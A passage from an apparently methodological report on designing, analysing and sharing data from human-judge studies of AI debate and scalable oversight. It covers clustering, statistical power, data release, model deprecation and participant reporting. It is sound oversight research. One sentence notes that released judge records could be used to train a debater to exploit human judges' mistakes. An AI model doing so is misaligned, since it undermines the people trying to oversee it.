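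In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, ten separate groups averaging 72 people each checked whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. One group worked without AI, and nine had different kinds of AI help. The main comparison included a term for each person but not for each sentence. All the groups checked the same set of sentences, so differences in difficulty should roughly cancel out. But the analysis could not account for a kind of help that worked much better on some sentences than on others.

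Mixed models don't make up for having too few judges or questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and for clustered questions it favours a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

### One debate per judge

If each person judges only one debate, m is 1 and the judge term disappears from the design effect, though judgments on the same question are still clustered. Judges also can't learn from an earlier case or carry over suspicion from a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this design, recruiting about 690 people and keeping 507.

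Recruitment is the main cost. The table gives the approximate numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%. The calculation again uses ρ = 0.1 for judges and leaves out clustering by question.

| Design | People | Total decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One decision per person | 582 | 582 |
| 20 decisions per person, all under one procedure | 86 | 1,720 |
| 20 decisions per person, ten under each procedure | 27 | 540 |

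The last design needs so few people because a good judge scores higher under both procedures, which doesn't change the difference between the two percentages. The lighthouse study used this design. The figure of 27 assumes that debate helps all judges equally. If the benefit varied between judges with a standard deviation of ten points, the team would need about 34. This design seems the most efficient for most comparisons of procedures, as long as judges get no feedback and use the procedures in a random order.

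In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each. They calculated that this gave them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect, 0.2 standard deviations, when testing whether people with the model's help beat the model alone. At ρ = 0.1, the 768 answers would carry as much information as 591 independent answers. Their second experiment planned more than six times as many answers, 5,088 from 106 people, but these would be equivalent to 893 independent answers, only about 50% more than in the first.

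### When one arm changes and the other does not

When the effects in two arms of an experiment are quite similar, one p-value can still fall just below 0.05 and the other well above it. Papers often report a significant improvement in one arm and no significant change in the other, and readers conclude that the arms differ when they may not.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether paying a bonus for accuracy changed the value of AI help, which consisted of search results and quotations without the AI's own verdict.

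| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | Effect in log-odds (standard error) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 67.3% | 73.3% | 0.308 (0.136) | 0.023 |
| Bonus | 68.9% | 72.4% | 0.130 (0.138) | 0.348 |

The team concluded that the bonus had reduced the benefit of the help. To test that, one has to compare the two effects directly. The four groups contained different people, so a simple formula gives a good approximation:

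z = (0.308 − 0.130) / √(0.136² + 0.138²) = 0.178 / 0.194 ≈ 0.92

The p-value is about 0.36. The experiment was too small to show whether the bonus removed the benefit or changed nothing. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take about nine times as many people. The team also ran the group with both help and a bonus a week later than the others, so even a clear difference could have had another cause.

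When the same judges appear in several arms, the simple formula no longer works, and the analyst should add an interaction term to the mixed model. In this example, the term would estimate how much the bonus changes the effect of help. Kelly and colleagues also recommend interaction terms for comparing subgroups, but warn that an interaction needs about four times the sample of a main effect. It needs more because it is a difference between two differences. Each difference uses only half the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again.

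*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a mixed model to study whether debate changes the influence of judges' prior beliefs. The odds ratio for judges with mainstream beliefs was 0.70 in consultancies and 1.10 in debates. Answering the question requires testing whether the ratio of the two odds ratios, about 1.6, differs from 1, rather than testing each one separately.

### Early looks and several tests

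A team that tests its data at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive. It can lower this to 5% by registering the five tests in advance and requiring p below about 0.016 at each. The team should schedule the tests by how many judges have finished, because the number of decisions is a poor measure of how much information it has. A safer reason to extend a study is that ρ is higher than the team assumed when planning. Someone can estimate ρ without learning which procedure is doing better, and the team can specify in its plan how many more judges to recruit for each value of ρ.

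When a study runs several tests, Holm's method protects against false positives as well as the Bonferroni correction does, but misses fewer real effects. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, compares the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

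Either correction would change the best result of Jain and colleagues. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, so their smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0056 to be significant, and it was 0.023. A follow-up found a benefit from the same help (p = 0.001), but it compared people who had help with an unassisted group from an earlier round. When the team later ran both groups at the same time, the benefit disappeared. The team attributes this to participants having become better at the task. Participants had improved, but the results would look much the same if the first one had been due to chance.

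### A threshold of 0.005

Kelly and colleagues want new causal claims about AI to meet a significance threshold of 0.005 because early studies set precedents and researchers have many choices in how they analyse their data. The stricter threshold cuts the risk of a false positive from 5% to 0.5% when there is no real effect. Its value to readers depends on what share of the tested ideas are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are true, with 80% power. At 0.05, they get 160 true findings and 40 false ones, so a fifth of their significant findings are wrong. At 0.005, with the same power, 4 of 164 are wrong.

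However, keeping the same power takes about 70% more data. In the design where each judge works under one procedure, the number of judges rises from 43 per arm to about 72. If teams keep their old sample sizes, their power falls from 80% to 50%, and they miss 100 of the 200 true ideas instead of 40. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines as a whole may be too demanding for small teams, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

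Using a single threshold also means treating all mistakes as equally serious. A good reason to be strict is that a developer could come to rely on debate if a study wrongly concluded that it works. But a strict threshold makes it easier to overlook harm. The sign of harm in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues had a p-value of 0.010, and a safety researcher would not want to dismiss it.

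For a first claim that a procedure works, a threshold of 0.005 seems worth the cost when the judges are ordinary adults recruited online. If they are doctors or lawyers, it may be better to report a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05 as suggestive, as Kelly and colleagues would label it, and spend the money on a replication. In either case the analysis must allow for clustering. With a design effect of 2.9, a team that ignored clustering and applied the 0.005 threshold would get a false positive about 10% of the time.

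## Releasing transcripts, judge decisions and interaction logs

Outsiders can correct a published result for clustering only if the team releases one row per decision, with a judge ID. The lighthouse team's two percentages don't show which judges always believed the consultant, which questions had disputable answers, or what the debaters wrote, all of which a good release lets other people examine.

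### One record, field by field

The table shows what the lighthouse team could release for Dana's debate about the beacon.

| Field | Dana's record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Record and condition | 0412, debate, three rounds | Separates the two procedures |
| Judge | J07, case 9 of 40 | Allows for clustering by judge, and for learning or fatigue |
| Question | Q23: why does the keeper switch off the beacon? | Allows for clustering by question |
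| Answers | A: to stop a ship flying into wreckage (correct). B: to hide the station from its owner | Lets a reader dispute the answer key |
| Order on screen | Debater A on the left | Tests whether position influenced the verdict |
| Model | Exact version, settings and a link to the prompts | Shows which system wrote the arguments |
| Transcript | All six speeches, with the yellow marks | Shows everything that Dana read |
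| Probability before the debate | Not asked | Would show what the debate changed |
| Verdict and final probability | A, 80% | Gives accuracy and the confidence score |
| Time | 11 minutes | Reveals judges who rushed |
| Exclusion | Kept | Lets others undo or extend the exclusions |
| Analysis code | Version 1.2, main regression | Reproduces the published figures |

When a judge was not asked a question, recording "not asked" is better than leaving a blank, which could also mean that the judge skipped the question or that the software failed. Asking judges for a probability before the debate is worth the few seconds it takes, because some will guess the answer from the question's wording alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* both describe asking every judge for an answer and a confidence rating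 before and after the session.

The team should also release the rows it excluded, with a reason for each. If it deletes them, nobody else can check whether the exclusions changed the result.

### What each level of release permits

Published totals let readers check a paper's arithmetic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* breaks down its 448 consultancies by whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer and whether the consultant was right. Multiplying each group's size by its accuracy gives 138 correct verdicts where the consultant agreed and 131 where it disagreed. The total, 269 out of 448, matches the reported 60.0%.

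When the same people answer twice, checking a significance test requires each person's two answers, because the totals don't show how many people switched in each direction. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which fits 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If 25 people switched to the right answer and 10 to the wrong one, a standard paired test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If 40 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, the totals are identical but the p-value is about 0.08. The paper reports 0.028, which readers can't check from the totals alone.

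Releasing individual decisions also lets analysts check whether a difference between procedures comes from who took part. Participants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates. With 448 sessions of each kind, that implies about 68 people judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. If the other 17 were weaker judges, they would account for some of debate's lead. The effect is probably small, because accuracy before the sessions was similar (61% for consultancies and 63% for debates). If each decision were labeled with a judge ID, an analyst could test this by comparing the two procedures among people who did both.

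Transcripts let other researchers test ideas the original team never had. For example, someone could count how often a lighthouse debater ignored a direct challenge, and whether judges noticed. Developers can also test an automated judge by giving it the same debates and comparing its verdicts with the answer key and with people's verdicts. Training an automated judge on human verdicts is riskier, because a model that learns to predict Dana's choices will learn her mistakes too. The developer therefore also needs the correct answers. Someone could also use the same records to train a debater to exploit those mistakes.

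Interaction logs show how people reached their verdicts. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants recorded their screens while they researched each question online. The team wanted to turn the videos into text for training models to research in the same way. Its first attempt detected only 24% to 30% of the events in three test videos, and most of what it reported was wrong. The team thought a second version, in which GPT-4o-mini read the text in selected frames, worked much better, but it had no matching annotations to measure this. Software that logs page visits and clicks as they happen would avoid most of this work.

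### A second look at people working with a chatbot

The 2022 experiment that Samuel Bowman led at Anthropic is the clearest example of why releasing conversations is valuable. Participants answered four-option questions from MMLU, which covers academic and professional exam subjects, and from QuALITY, where they had five minutes with each story. They could question a chatbot they knew was unreliable. The team began with ten people and removed two who did unusually well, because sandwiching needs non-experts, which left four people on each task. They answered 100 questions with the chatbot before starting a separate set without it, and saw the correct answer after each question.

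| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

(The chatbot's "best" attempt was the one that a separate scoring model preferred.)

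People using the chatbot clearly did better than either people alone or the chatbot alone. On MMLU, participants said it helped to ask for individual facts first, to ask whether each option was true or false, and to reset the conversation so that the chatbot would not generate more arguments for an earlier mistake. If these tactics produced the gain, non-experts were catching a model's errors, as oversight requires.

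The paper prints four randomly chosen conversations, all of which ended in a correct answer, and one that the team picked to show the chatbot misleading someone. Five conversations are too few to tell whether the tactics worked. Recchia and colleagues used the experiment's supporting data and a replication dataset from Bowman's team to compare how many messages people sent before right and wrong answers.

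| Dataset | Decisions | Average messages, right answers | Average messages, wrong answers | Odds ratio per extra message | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 399 | 4.52 | 5.60 | 0.93 | 0.016 |
| MMLU, replication | 400 | 3.61 | 5.80 | 0.85 | < 0.001 |
| QuALITY, original | 398 | 4.53 | 4.54 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| QuALITY, replication | 400 | 4.35 | 4.59 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 0.93). In both MMLU datasets, people were also right less often when they had sent more than one message, and when they had reset the conversation at least once.

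Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have used a simple strategy on MMLU, answering from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferring to the chatbot. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose people either know an answer or guess at random among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the chatbot's answer on the other 57% of questions, and it is right 57.2% of the time there too, they score

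0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

The real participants scored 75.4%, so deference could account for the whole gain on MMLU even if no one caught an error. The close match is partly luck, because people often have some idea of the answer and the chatbot may do worse on questions that people find hard.

This kind of advantage shrinks as models improve. In the calculation, people's lead over the chatbot is 0.43 times the chatbot's error rate, so it falls from 18 percentage points when the chatbot is right 57% of the time to 4 points when it is right 90% of the time.

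The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy. People probably ask more when a question is hard, so longer conversations could be correlated with wrong answers even if every message helped. The tests also treat about 400 decisions as independent, although in the original MMLU data only four people made them. One talkative participant who was often wrong could have produced much of the pattern there. The stronger result in the replication data makes that less likely, but the analysis was exploratory and Recchia's team did not find the pattern in its own experiment.

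The odds ratios for the two tasks were also almost the same in the replication data (0.85 and 0.87), although Recchia and colleagues concluded that the pattern appeared on MMLU but not on QuALITY. The number of messages varied much less on QuALITY, which made an effect harder to detect.

Message counts are a crude measure of deference. In one of the printed conversations, a participant asked about the sociologist Max Weber three times, resetting the chatbot between attempts. The third time, the participant pasted in all four options and chose the one the chatbot picked. Despite the repeated questions, this looks more like deference than cross-examination.

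All four participants on a task answered the same questions, so an analyst could run a better test on the same data by comparing people who sent many messages with people who sent few on the same question. This would remove most of the effect of difficulty. The analyst could also read the conversations to see how often people rejected the chatbot's answers and whether they were right to. Until someone does this, the experiment is poor evidence that people can catch a chatbot's mistakes, though it is good evidence that people and a chatbot can do better together than apart.

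### What debate studies have released

The main debate experiments with human judges have a good record of sharing data. In *All of Sam Bowman's Comments + Replies*, Bowman mentioned that his New York University group released data with its paper on "a similar debate setup", probably the study by Michael and colleagues.

Khan and colleagues released 6,476 human judgments and a website for browsing the transcripts. Their code repository, *llm debate*, contains compressed files of debates from the human trial, the software for showing debates to judges, and an example script for repeating a human experiment. A mirror of the repository's description was still online in May 2026. One outside user reran the code on 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in every role, including the judge, in about four hours for around $60. Checking the experiments with model judges is therefore inexpensive, but checking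 the human results requires recruiting people again or reanalysing the released judgments.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* both link to code and data on GitHub. The first study produced 896 sessions, each with answers, confidence ratings and a written justification from the judge. The second analysed human decisions and more than 75,000 model decisions.

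Linked files may be incomplete, and the code may not run. Kelly and colleagues distinguish four levels of openness. At Level 1, researchers disclose whether they shared their data and other materials. At Level 2, they make these available to others. At Level 3, an independent person confirms that the release is complete and that the code produces the reported results. Level 4 covers checks for reproducibility, robustness and replicability. A paper with a working link and complete files reaches Level 2, but Level 3 is worth pursuing because Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

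Owners can change or delete a GitHub repository at any time, so a team should also deposit a fixed copy in a research archive such as OSF or Zenodo and cite that copy in the paper.

Rules that require sharing give outsiders something to check, and they also seem to improve reproducibility. According to Kelly and colleagues, the reproducibility study by Miske's team found that journals with such rules publish more reproducible results. The study was not an experiment, however, and those journals may also attract more careful authors.

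### Reasons for withholding data, and remedies

Preparing a release takes time. When someone asked Bowman for unpublished material from another project, he replied that sharing it was possible but cumbersome, and that his team would by default wait for the full paper. Preparation takes much less work if a team designs the release file before the first session and has the software fill it in.

Participants can reveal identifying details when they write freely. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* explained their verdicts on COVID-19 claims in writing, and the team also recorded their political stance. Someone who knew a participant might recognise them from the combination. A team can replace recruitment-site identifiers with random numbers, publish durations instead of dates and times, group ages into bands, and have someone read every free-text answer before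 release. Screen recordings need more care because they capture whatever is on the page. Recchia's team replaced sensitive information in its text versions with placeholders.

Replacing names with random numbers gives participants little protection in a very small study. Bowman's team thanked all ten participants by name, so a colleague who knew how one of them worked might recognize that person's conversations. A team in this position should get each participant's consent to the release, or publish the names separately from any account of the study.

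Teams can easily avoid ending up with data that participants never agreed to release. The instructions in the 2022 experiment told participants that everything they typed, along with their ratings and choices, might eventually be published, and asked them to leave out personal information. A team that forgot to ask for consent can contact its participants again, or seek its ethics board's approval to release the decisions without the free text. Debates that a model wrote in full before the session, like the one Dana read, contain nothing from the judges, so the team doesn't need the judges' consent to release them.

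A developer may want to keep the description of an unreleased model and its prompts confidential. This makes the study harder to repeat, because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, repeating work on closed models depends on logs, prompts and metadata. The developer can still release the transcripts and decisions under a code name for the model, and publish the rest once the model is public. Until then, an independent auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can run the analysis and report whether the figures match. Outsiders can also learn a lot without the model. For example, the reanalysis of Bowman's experiment needed only the conversations and answers.

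**Persuasive false arguments.** Half of all consultancies argue for a wrong answer. A false claim about a fictional character does no harm, but a well-written case against an accurate medical claim could mislead someone who finds it out of context. Each record should include the correct answer and a source alongside the argument, so that anyone who opens it sees the correction. For most topics that is enough, because anyone can already get similar arguments from a public chatbot. If an argument could lead to serious harm, the team can require researchers to apply for access.

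Released questions may end up in the training data of later models, because developers train on text from the web. A model that has seen the lighthouse questions with their answers could judge from memory, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence about debate. Putting the data in a password-protected file, with the password in the accompanying instructions, blocks most automated collection. Adding a unique string of characters to every file lets developers find and remove the data, if they look for it. Neither method is reliable, so a team that expects others to repeat its experiment should keep some questions unpublished. Bowman's team took a related precaution and used only the validation portions of MMLU and QuALITY, so that researchers would not read the test portions.

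Questions can leak to human judges too. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues reworded law and surgery questions until a Google search no longer found the originals, because participants would research the questions online. Once someone publishes the reworded versions with their answers, new participants can find those online. A second team would then need new questions of similar difficulty or a set that the first team had shared only on request.

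## Recording the model, the prompts and the interface

A team repeating a study can recruit new judges and write new questions, but it may be unable to get the model. The main experiments with human judges mostly used commercial models, which run on the developer's computers. Researchers use them through an API, a service that lets one program send requests to another. They never hold a copy, so outsiders can't run a model once the developer withdraws it.

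### Which models are still available

Recchia and colleagues relied mainly on two OpenAI models that are no longer available through the company's standard API. Participants in the first experiment chatted with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the version of 1 March 2023, which OpenAI withdrew in September 2024, before the paper came out. The second experiment used gpt-4-0613 to write the answers and the research guidelines. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's record of withdrawn models, that model's shutdown date was 23 October 2026. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown.

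| Model | Use in research with human judges | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Live chat in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-0613 | Answers and guidelines in their second experiment | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (last version) | An outside user's rerun of Khan and colleagues' code | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Recchia's team trained a copy on 72 records of how its two best participants did their research | 14 January 2027 |

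The retirement date also depends on where a team gets the model. Microsoft planned to keep gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on its own cloud service until January 2025, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*. Customers who had left automatic updates on would start moving to a newer version on 13 November 2024, so an experiment running there that month could have changed models without any action by the team. Studies that use a chat app can lose their model sooner. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates GPT-4o's removal from the app to February 2026, eleven months before OpenAI plans to remove the last versions from the API.

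### What developers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but warns that it may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for its remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a user on its developer forum complained that this was less than it had promised. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through the sales team after a shutdown. Even six months is a short time for another team to read the paper, find funding and recruit judges.

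Anthropic has promised to preserve its old models but has not promised to keep them running. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic listed limits on research among the downsides of retiring models, but said that the expense of serving models grows roughly in proportion to the number served. It has since made one exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers through the API to people who apply. The company says it will grant access liberally. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such commitment for other models.

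If a developer preserves a model's weights, researchers can rerun a study later, but only with the developer's agreement. A team that doesn't want to depend on a developer can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and archive a copy with the data. This seems the best choice when the claim is about debate in general, but it doesn't help when the purpose is to test whether people can supervise a particular closed model.

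Published shutdown dates are sometimes wrong, so a team planning to repeat a study should send the model a request to check that it is still available. A commenter under *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, noticed that the company had announced an October 2026 shutdown for a version of GPT-4 Turbo that it had already switched off in March.

### The same question, a different answer

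A language model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to the possible words. Two judges who type the same question may therefore get opposite answers, and a small change in wording can also change the answer.

The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how much the prompt and interface can matter. The team had recorded the model's guesses with a prompt that asked for a single letter, A or B, but participants could word the questions themselves or press a button to make the model answer again. They read all 72 conversations in which the participant was right although the recorded guess was wrong, and sorted them by what had happened.

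| What happened in the conversation | Number |
|---|---|
| The model supported the correct answer and did not plainly contradict itself later | 20 |
| The participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both | 40 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
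| The participant broke the rules and asked an outside source | 1 |

The team presumes that differences in wording, chance, or both caused the 20 reversals. Whatever the cause, 28% of the apparent catches involved no error. Only the 40 conversations in the second row look like successful oversight.

The team examined only conversations that ended in a correct answer, so the 20 reversals it found among the 192 conversations with a wrong guess (about 10%) are a minimum, and the true number was probably higher. The model may also have switched from right to wrong in some of the 576 conversations where its guess was correct. Nobody measured how often the model was right in the chats, so the comparison between participants (71%) and the model alone (75%) is less exact than it looks.

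A better method is to ask the model each question perhaps 20 times in advance. The team can then set aside questions on which the model's answers are split about evenly, and test whether people catch errors on questions it gets wrong almost every time.

### Models that change during a study

In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers for RAND, a US research institute. All 16 had run or were running human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance, often on tasks relevant to biological or cyber attacks. The resulting paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), identifies nine problems of method and rates how specific each is to language models. Only changes to the model during a study received the highest rating.

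One interviewee, a cybersecurity researcher, described planning an experiment around public models that could run code and install software. The same model later began to refuse more requests, and the version the team had planned around was no longer available. The interviewee said that if a model is updated unnoticed during a three-month study, results from before and after the update are not comparable.

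A model update during a study does more damage when it affects one condition more than another. Suppose an update makes a model clearer and raises judges' accuracy by six points under both debate and consultancy. If a team runs all its consultancies before the update and all its debates after it, the team will overstate debate's lead by six points. If each judge does both in random order, the update affects both procedures about equally and the measured lead stays roughly right, though it then describes a mixture of two models. Paskov and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that studies lasting weeks or months are at greater risk than short laboratory tasks.

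The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, to label every version of the model and of the system around it, and to let researchers use old versions in secure environments. These remedies would work, but they all need the developers' cooperation, and only one of the 16 interviewees (from 53 people approached) worked at an AI company. Researchers can already request a dated version instead of the latest one, as Kelly and colleagues also advise, and keep full interaction logs.

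Recording a dated model version may not be enough, because a developer can change the safety filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing its name. An easy safeguard is to send the same 50 test prompts every day of the study. If refusals jump from one to ten, the team knows when something changed.

### Fixed transcripts and live conversations

A withdrawn model is much less of a problem when a study uses fixed transcripts. Everyone in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues read answers that gpt-4-0613 had written in advance. Another team with those 48 answers and the guidelines can still give new participants the same text, so the model's wording can't explain any difference in results.

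The participants could do research online but were not allowed to use chatbots. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so a participant following the same rule today could get AI help without asking for it.

The first experiment is harder to repeat because each participant's questions shaped the model's replies. Even if gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 were still available, a second team using the same prompts, interface and instructions would get new conversations, so it could test only whether the procedure works on average. The original experiment tested whether people could question a model themselves. Having new judges read the old conversations would instead test how well people judge a finished exchange.

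Live conversation is worth the trouble when a study tests questioning skill. Fixed transcripts are usually better for comparing two procedures, and they may not lose much realism. Recchia and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues found little difference between consultancies with and without live questions.

The main weakness of fixed transcripts is that one unusually good or bad debate affects every judge who reads it. In the lighthouse study, 12 judges read the same debate about each story. With the same number of decisions, the team could have generated three debates per story, given each to four judges, and measured how much the result depended on which debate the judges read.

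### What to save

| Record | What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The full dated name, for every text a model wrote | "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could mean any of at least four versions |
| Date | The time of every request | Shows which replies came before an update |
| System prompt | The full instructions the model received before the conversation, in the team's own files | OpenAI scheduled its service for storing prompts to close on 30 November 2026 |
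| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the word choice is), length limits, number of attempts and how the team chose among them | The best of 16 attempts may be far more persuasive than the first |
| Tools | Any web search, code or documents the model could use | The model may have looked up the answer |
| Interface | Screenshots of every screen, and the code | A button for a new answer lets judges see whether the model changes its mind |
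| Instructions | Everything participants read, including tips | Advice on how to question a model may cause part of the effect |
| Output | Every reply, including refusals and replies that a participant replaced | A judge may have relied on a reply missing from the final transcript |
| Changes | What changed, when, and for which participants | Lets others analyse the periods separately |

The paper by Recchia and colleagues is unusually detailed, but it doesn't make clear which model wrote the paired arguments in the first experiment. The main text lists gpt-4-0613, while an appendix lists ChatGPT 3.5. If GPT-4, the stronger model, wrote the arguments, their apparent benefit on questions where the chat model guessed wrong might have come from GPT-4's extra knowledge rather than from seeing both sides. A version name stored with each argument would show which model wrote it.

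Instructions to participants deserve the same care. Between the two waves of their second experiment, the researchers changed when participants should start the 20-minute timer and began requiring a written explanation of each answer, which had been optional. Either change could affect how carefully people worked. The paper prints both sets of instructions, so a team repeating the study can choose which to follow. Company reports are often much vaguer. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that model cards, the documents developers publish about new models, often leave out whether participants had a day or a week.

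Teams should save these records during the study, because nobody can recreate a model's replies once the model is withdrawn. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum asked for archived outputs from two GPT-3.5 versions that the company had withdrawn two years earlier, and had received no reply a month later.

### Repeating a study with a newer model

Repeating a debate study with a newer model can't be a direct replication. It still counts as a replication if the original claim was about debate with any model that knows more than its judges, but it is a new study if the claim was only about the original model.

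Using a better model changes the test. Recchia and colleagues chose their questions so that GPT-3.5 got exactly 75% right, which gave them 192 conversations with a wrong guess. If a newer model got 95% right, the same design would produce only 38. A team repeating the study could find harder questions to bring accuracy back down to 75%, but then both the model and the questions would be new. If the claim is about how well people catch errors, keeping the error rate the same seems more important than keeping the questions, because people can only catch errors that occur.

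Cost is another obstacle. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a team didn't try another model, as if the study were an automated test, but rerunning it would mean recruiting a new group of people. Another said that even the same participants would perform differently six months later, because people become more familiar with chatbots. Preserving the model therefore wouldn't make an old experiment exactly repeatable.

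If the original transcripts exist, a second team can separate the effect of the model from other differences. New judges for the lighthouse study could read some of the old debates and consultancies, along with some written by a newer model about the same stories. If debate's ten-point lead appeared with the old transcripts but not the new ones, the newer model would be the likely reason. If it appeared with neither, the first result was probably a fluke or depended on the original judges. Telling these outcomes apart requires comparing debate's lead on the old transcripts with its lead on the new ones, which takes many more judges than a simple repeat.

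Original authors can prevent much of the argument over failed replications by stating in advance which models their claim covers, for example any model that answers between 60% and 90% of the questions correctly. Otherwise, they can dismiss every failed replication on the grounds that it used a different model.

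## Reporting who the participants were and what they were paid

Even with the original transcripts, a second team can get a different result because its judges are different people, and individuals vary a lot. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored 50% and 58%. A second team therefore needs to know how the first one found, trained, paid and filtered its participants.

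### What three studies reported

| | Khan and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 30 people from Pareto, a platform that recruits by referral | 192 UK users of Prolific | Prolific users, 475 in the first wave |
| Screening | Reasoning skills, as judged by Pareto | 97% approval rating and a computer | "General competency" |
| Expertise | No subject knowledge required | Planned to bar people with relevant experience, then dropped the rule | No test of fact-checking ability |
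| Language | Fluent English | No separate language test described | Not stated |
| Training | Two weeks with 24 questions each, then a calibration game | Tutorial, typically 18 minutes | Short tutorial and a quiz |
| Pay | $35 an hour | £18.16 for the session | By the hour |
| Bonus | None described | £6, which nobody earned | An extra hour's pay for 80% accuracy, in three groups |
| Repeat participation | Same judges throughout | Pilot participants could not return | Allowed within a group, and across some waves |
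| Exclusions | Nine people, before the main trials | People who rushed or failed the quiz, with replacements | Ratings beyond the first 28 or 42 per person |
| Missing from the account of recruitment and exclusions | Judges' country and age | How many people the team replaced | Hourly rate, country and the meaning of "general competency" |

An approval rating records how often earlier researchers accepted someone's work, so it is better evidence of diligence than of ability. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues used a stricter screen, inviting only freelancers who had finished a small version of the task and whom a project manager or the lead researcher considered prompt, committed and cooperative. Another team could copy the trial task but would have to judge commitment for itself. Recchia and colleagues also let participants pass the work to someone else, and at least one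 did, so a single judge number may refer to two people.

Expertise matters more in oversight studies than in most experiments, because a judge who already knows the answer isn't overseeing anything. General ability may matter too. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people with higher numeracy scores were right somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.25). In the second, neither experience of medicine, law or constructed languages nor native-level English made a significant difference. English did appear to help in the second wave alone (p = 0.036), but this is weak evidence given how many comparisons were possible. The main model left out nine people who skipped the background questions. The team sensibly reran it without those questions, using all 106 people, and found the same pattern.

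### Training and practice

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study had far more practice than the phrase "non-expert judges" suggests. Before the final trial, they made 2,362 judgments in seven smaller experiments, or about 112 per judge. During training, many believed they could raise their score by always claiming maximum confidence, although the scoring rule penalized this. The team removed the score and had everyone spend an hour or two on a calibration game. A team that repeated the study without this step might find that its judges were much more overconfident, and wrongly attribute this to the debates.

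In the study by Jain and colleagues, practice may have affected accuracy more than AI help did. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in the third. The best kind of help had raised accuracy by only six points, on the sentences where the AI was least confident. On those same sentences, showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made no significant difference in the second wave, but lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% in the third. A team that recruited only beginners could miss this drop.

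Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because people who found the work difficult may have stopped coming back. Comparing each person's early and late sessions would help separate the effect of practice from that of dropout, but only if participants keep the same ID number across waves.

Drop-outs distort results most when they differ between procedures. If debates are more tiring to read than consultancies, the least patient judges may leave the debate group, which will raise its accuracy even if debates don't improve judgments. A paper should therefore report how many people started and finished under each procedure, and how much work is missing from those who stayed. Khan and colleagues, for example, gave 21 judges 47 questions each and collected 953 of the 987 possible judgments.

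### How an exclusion rule changes the result

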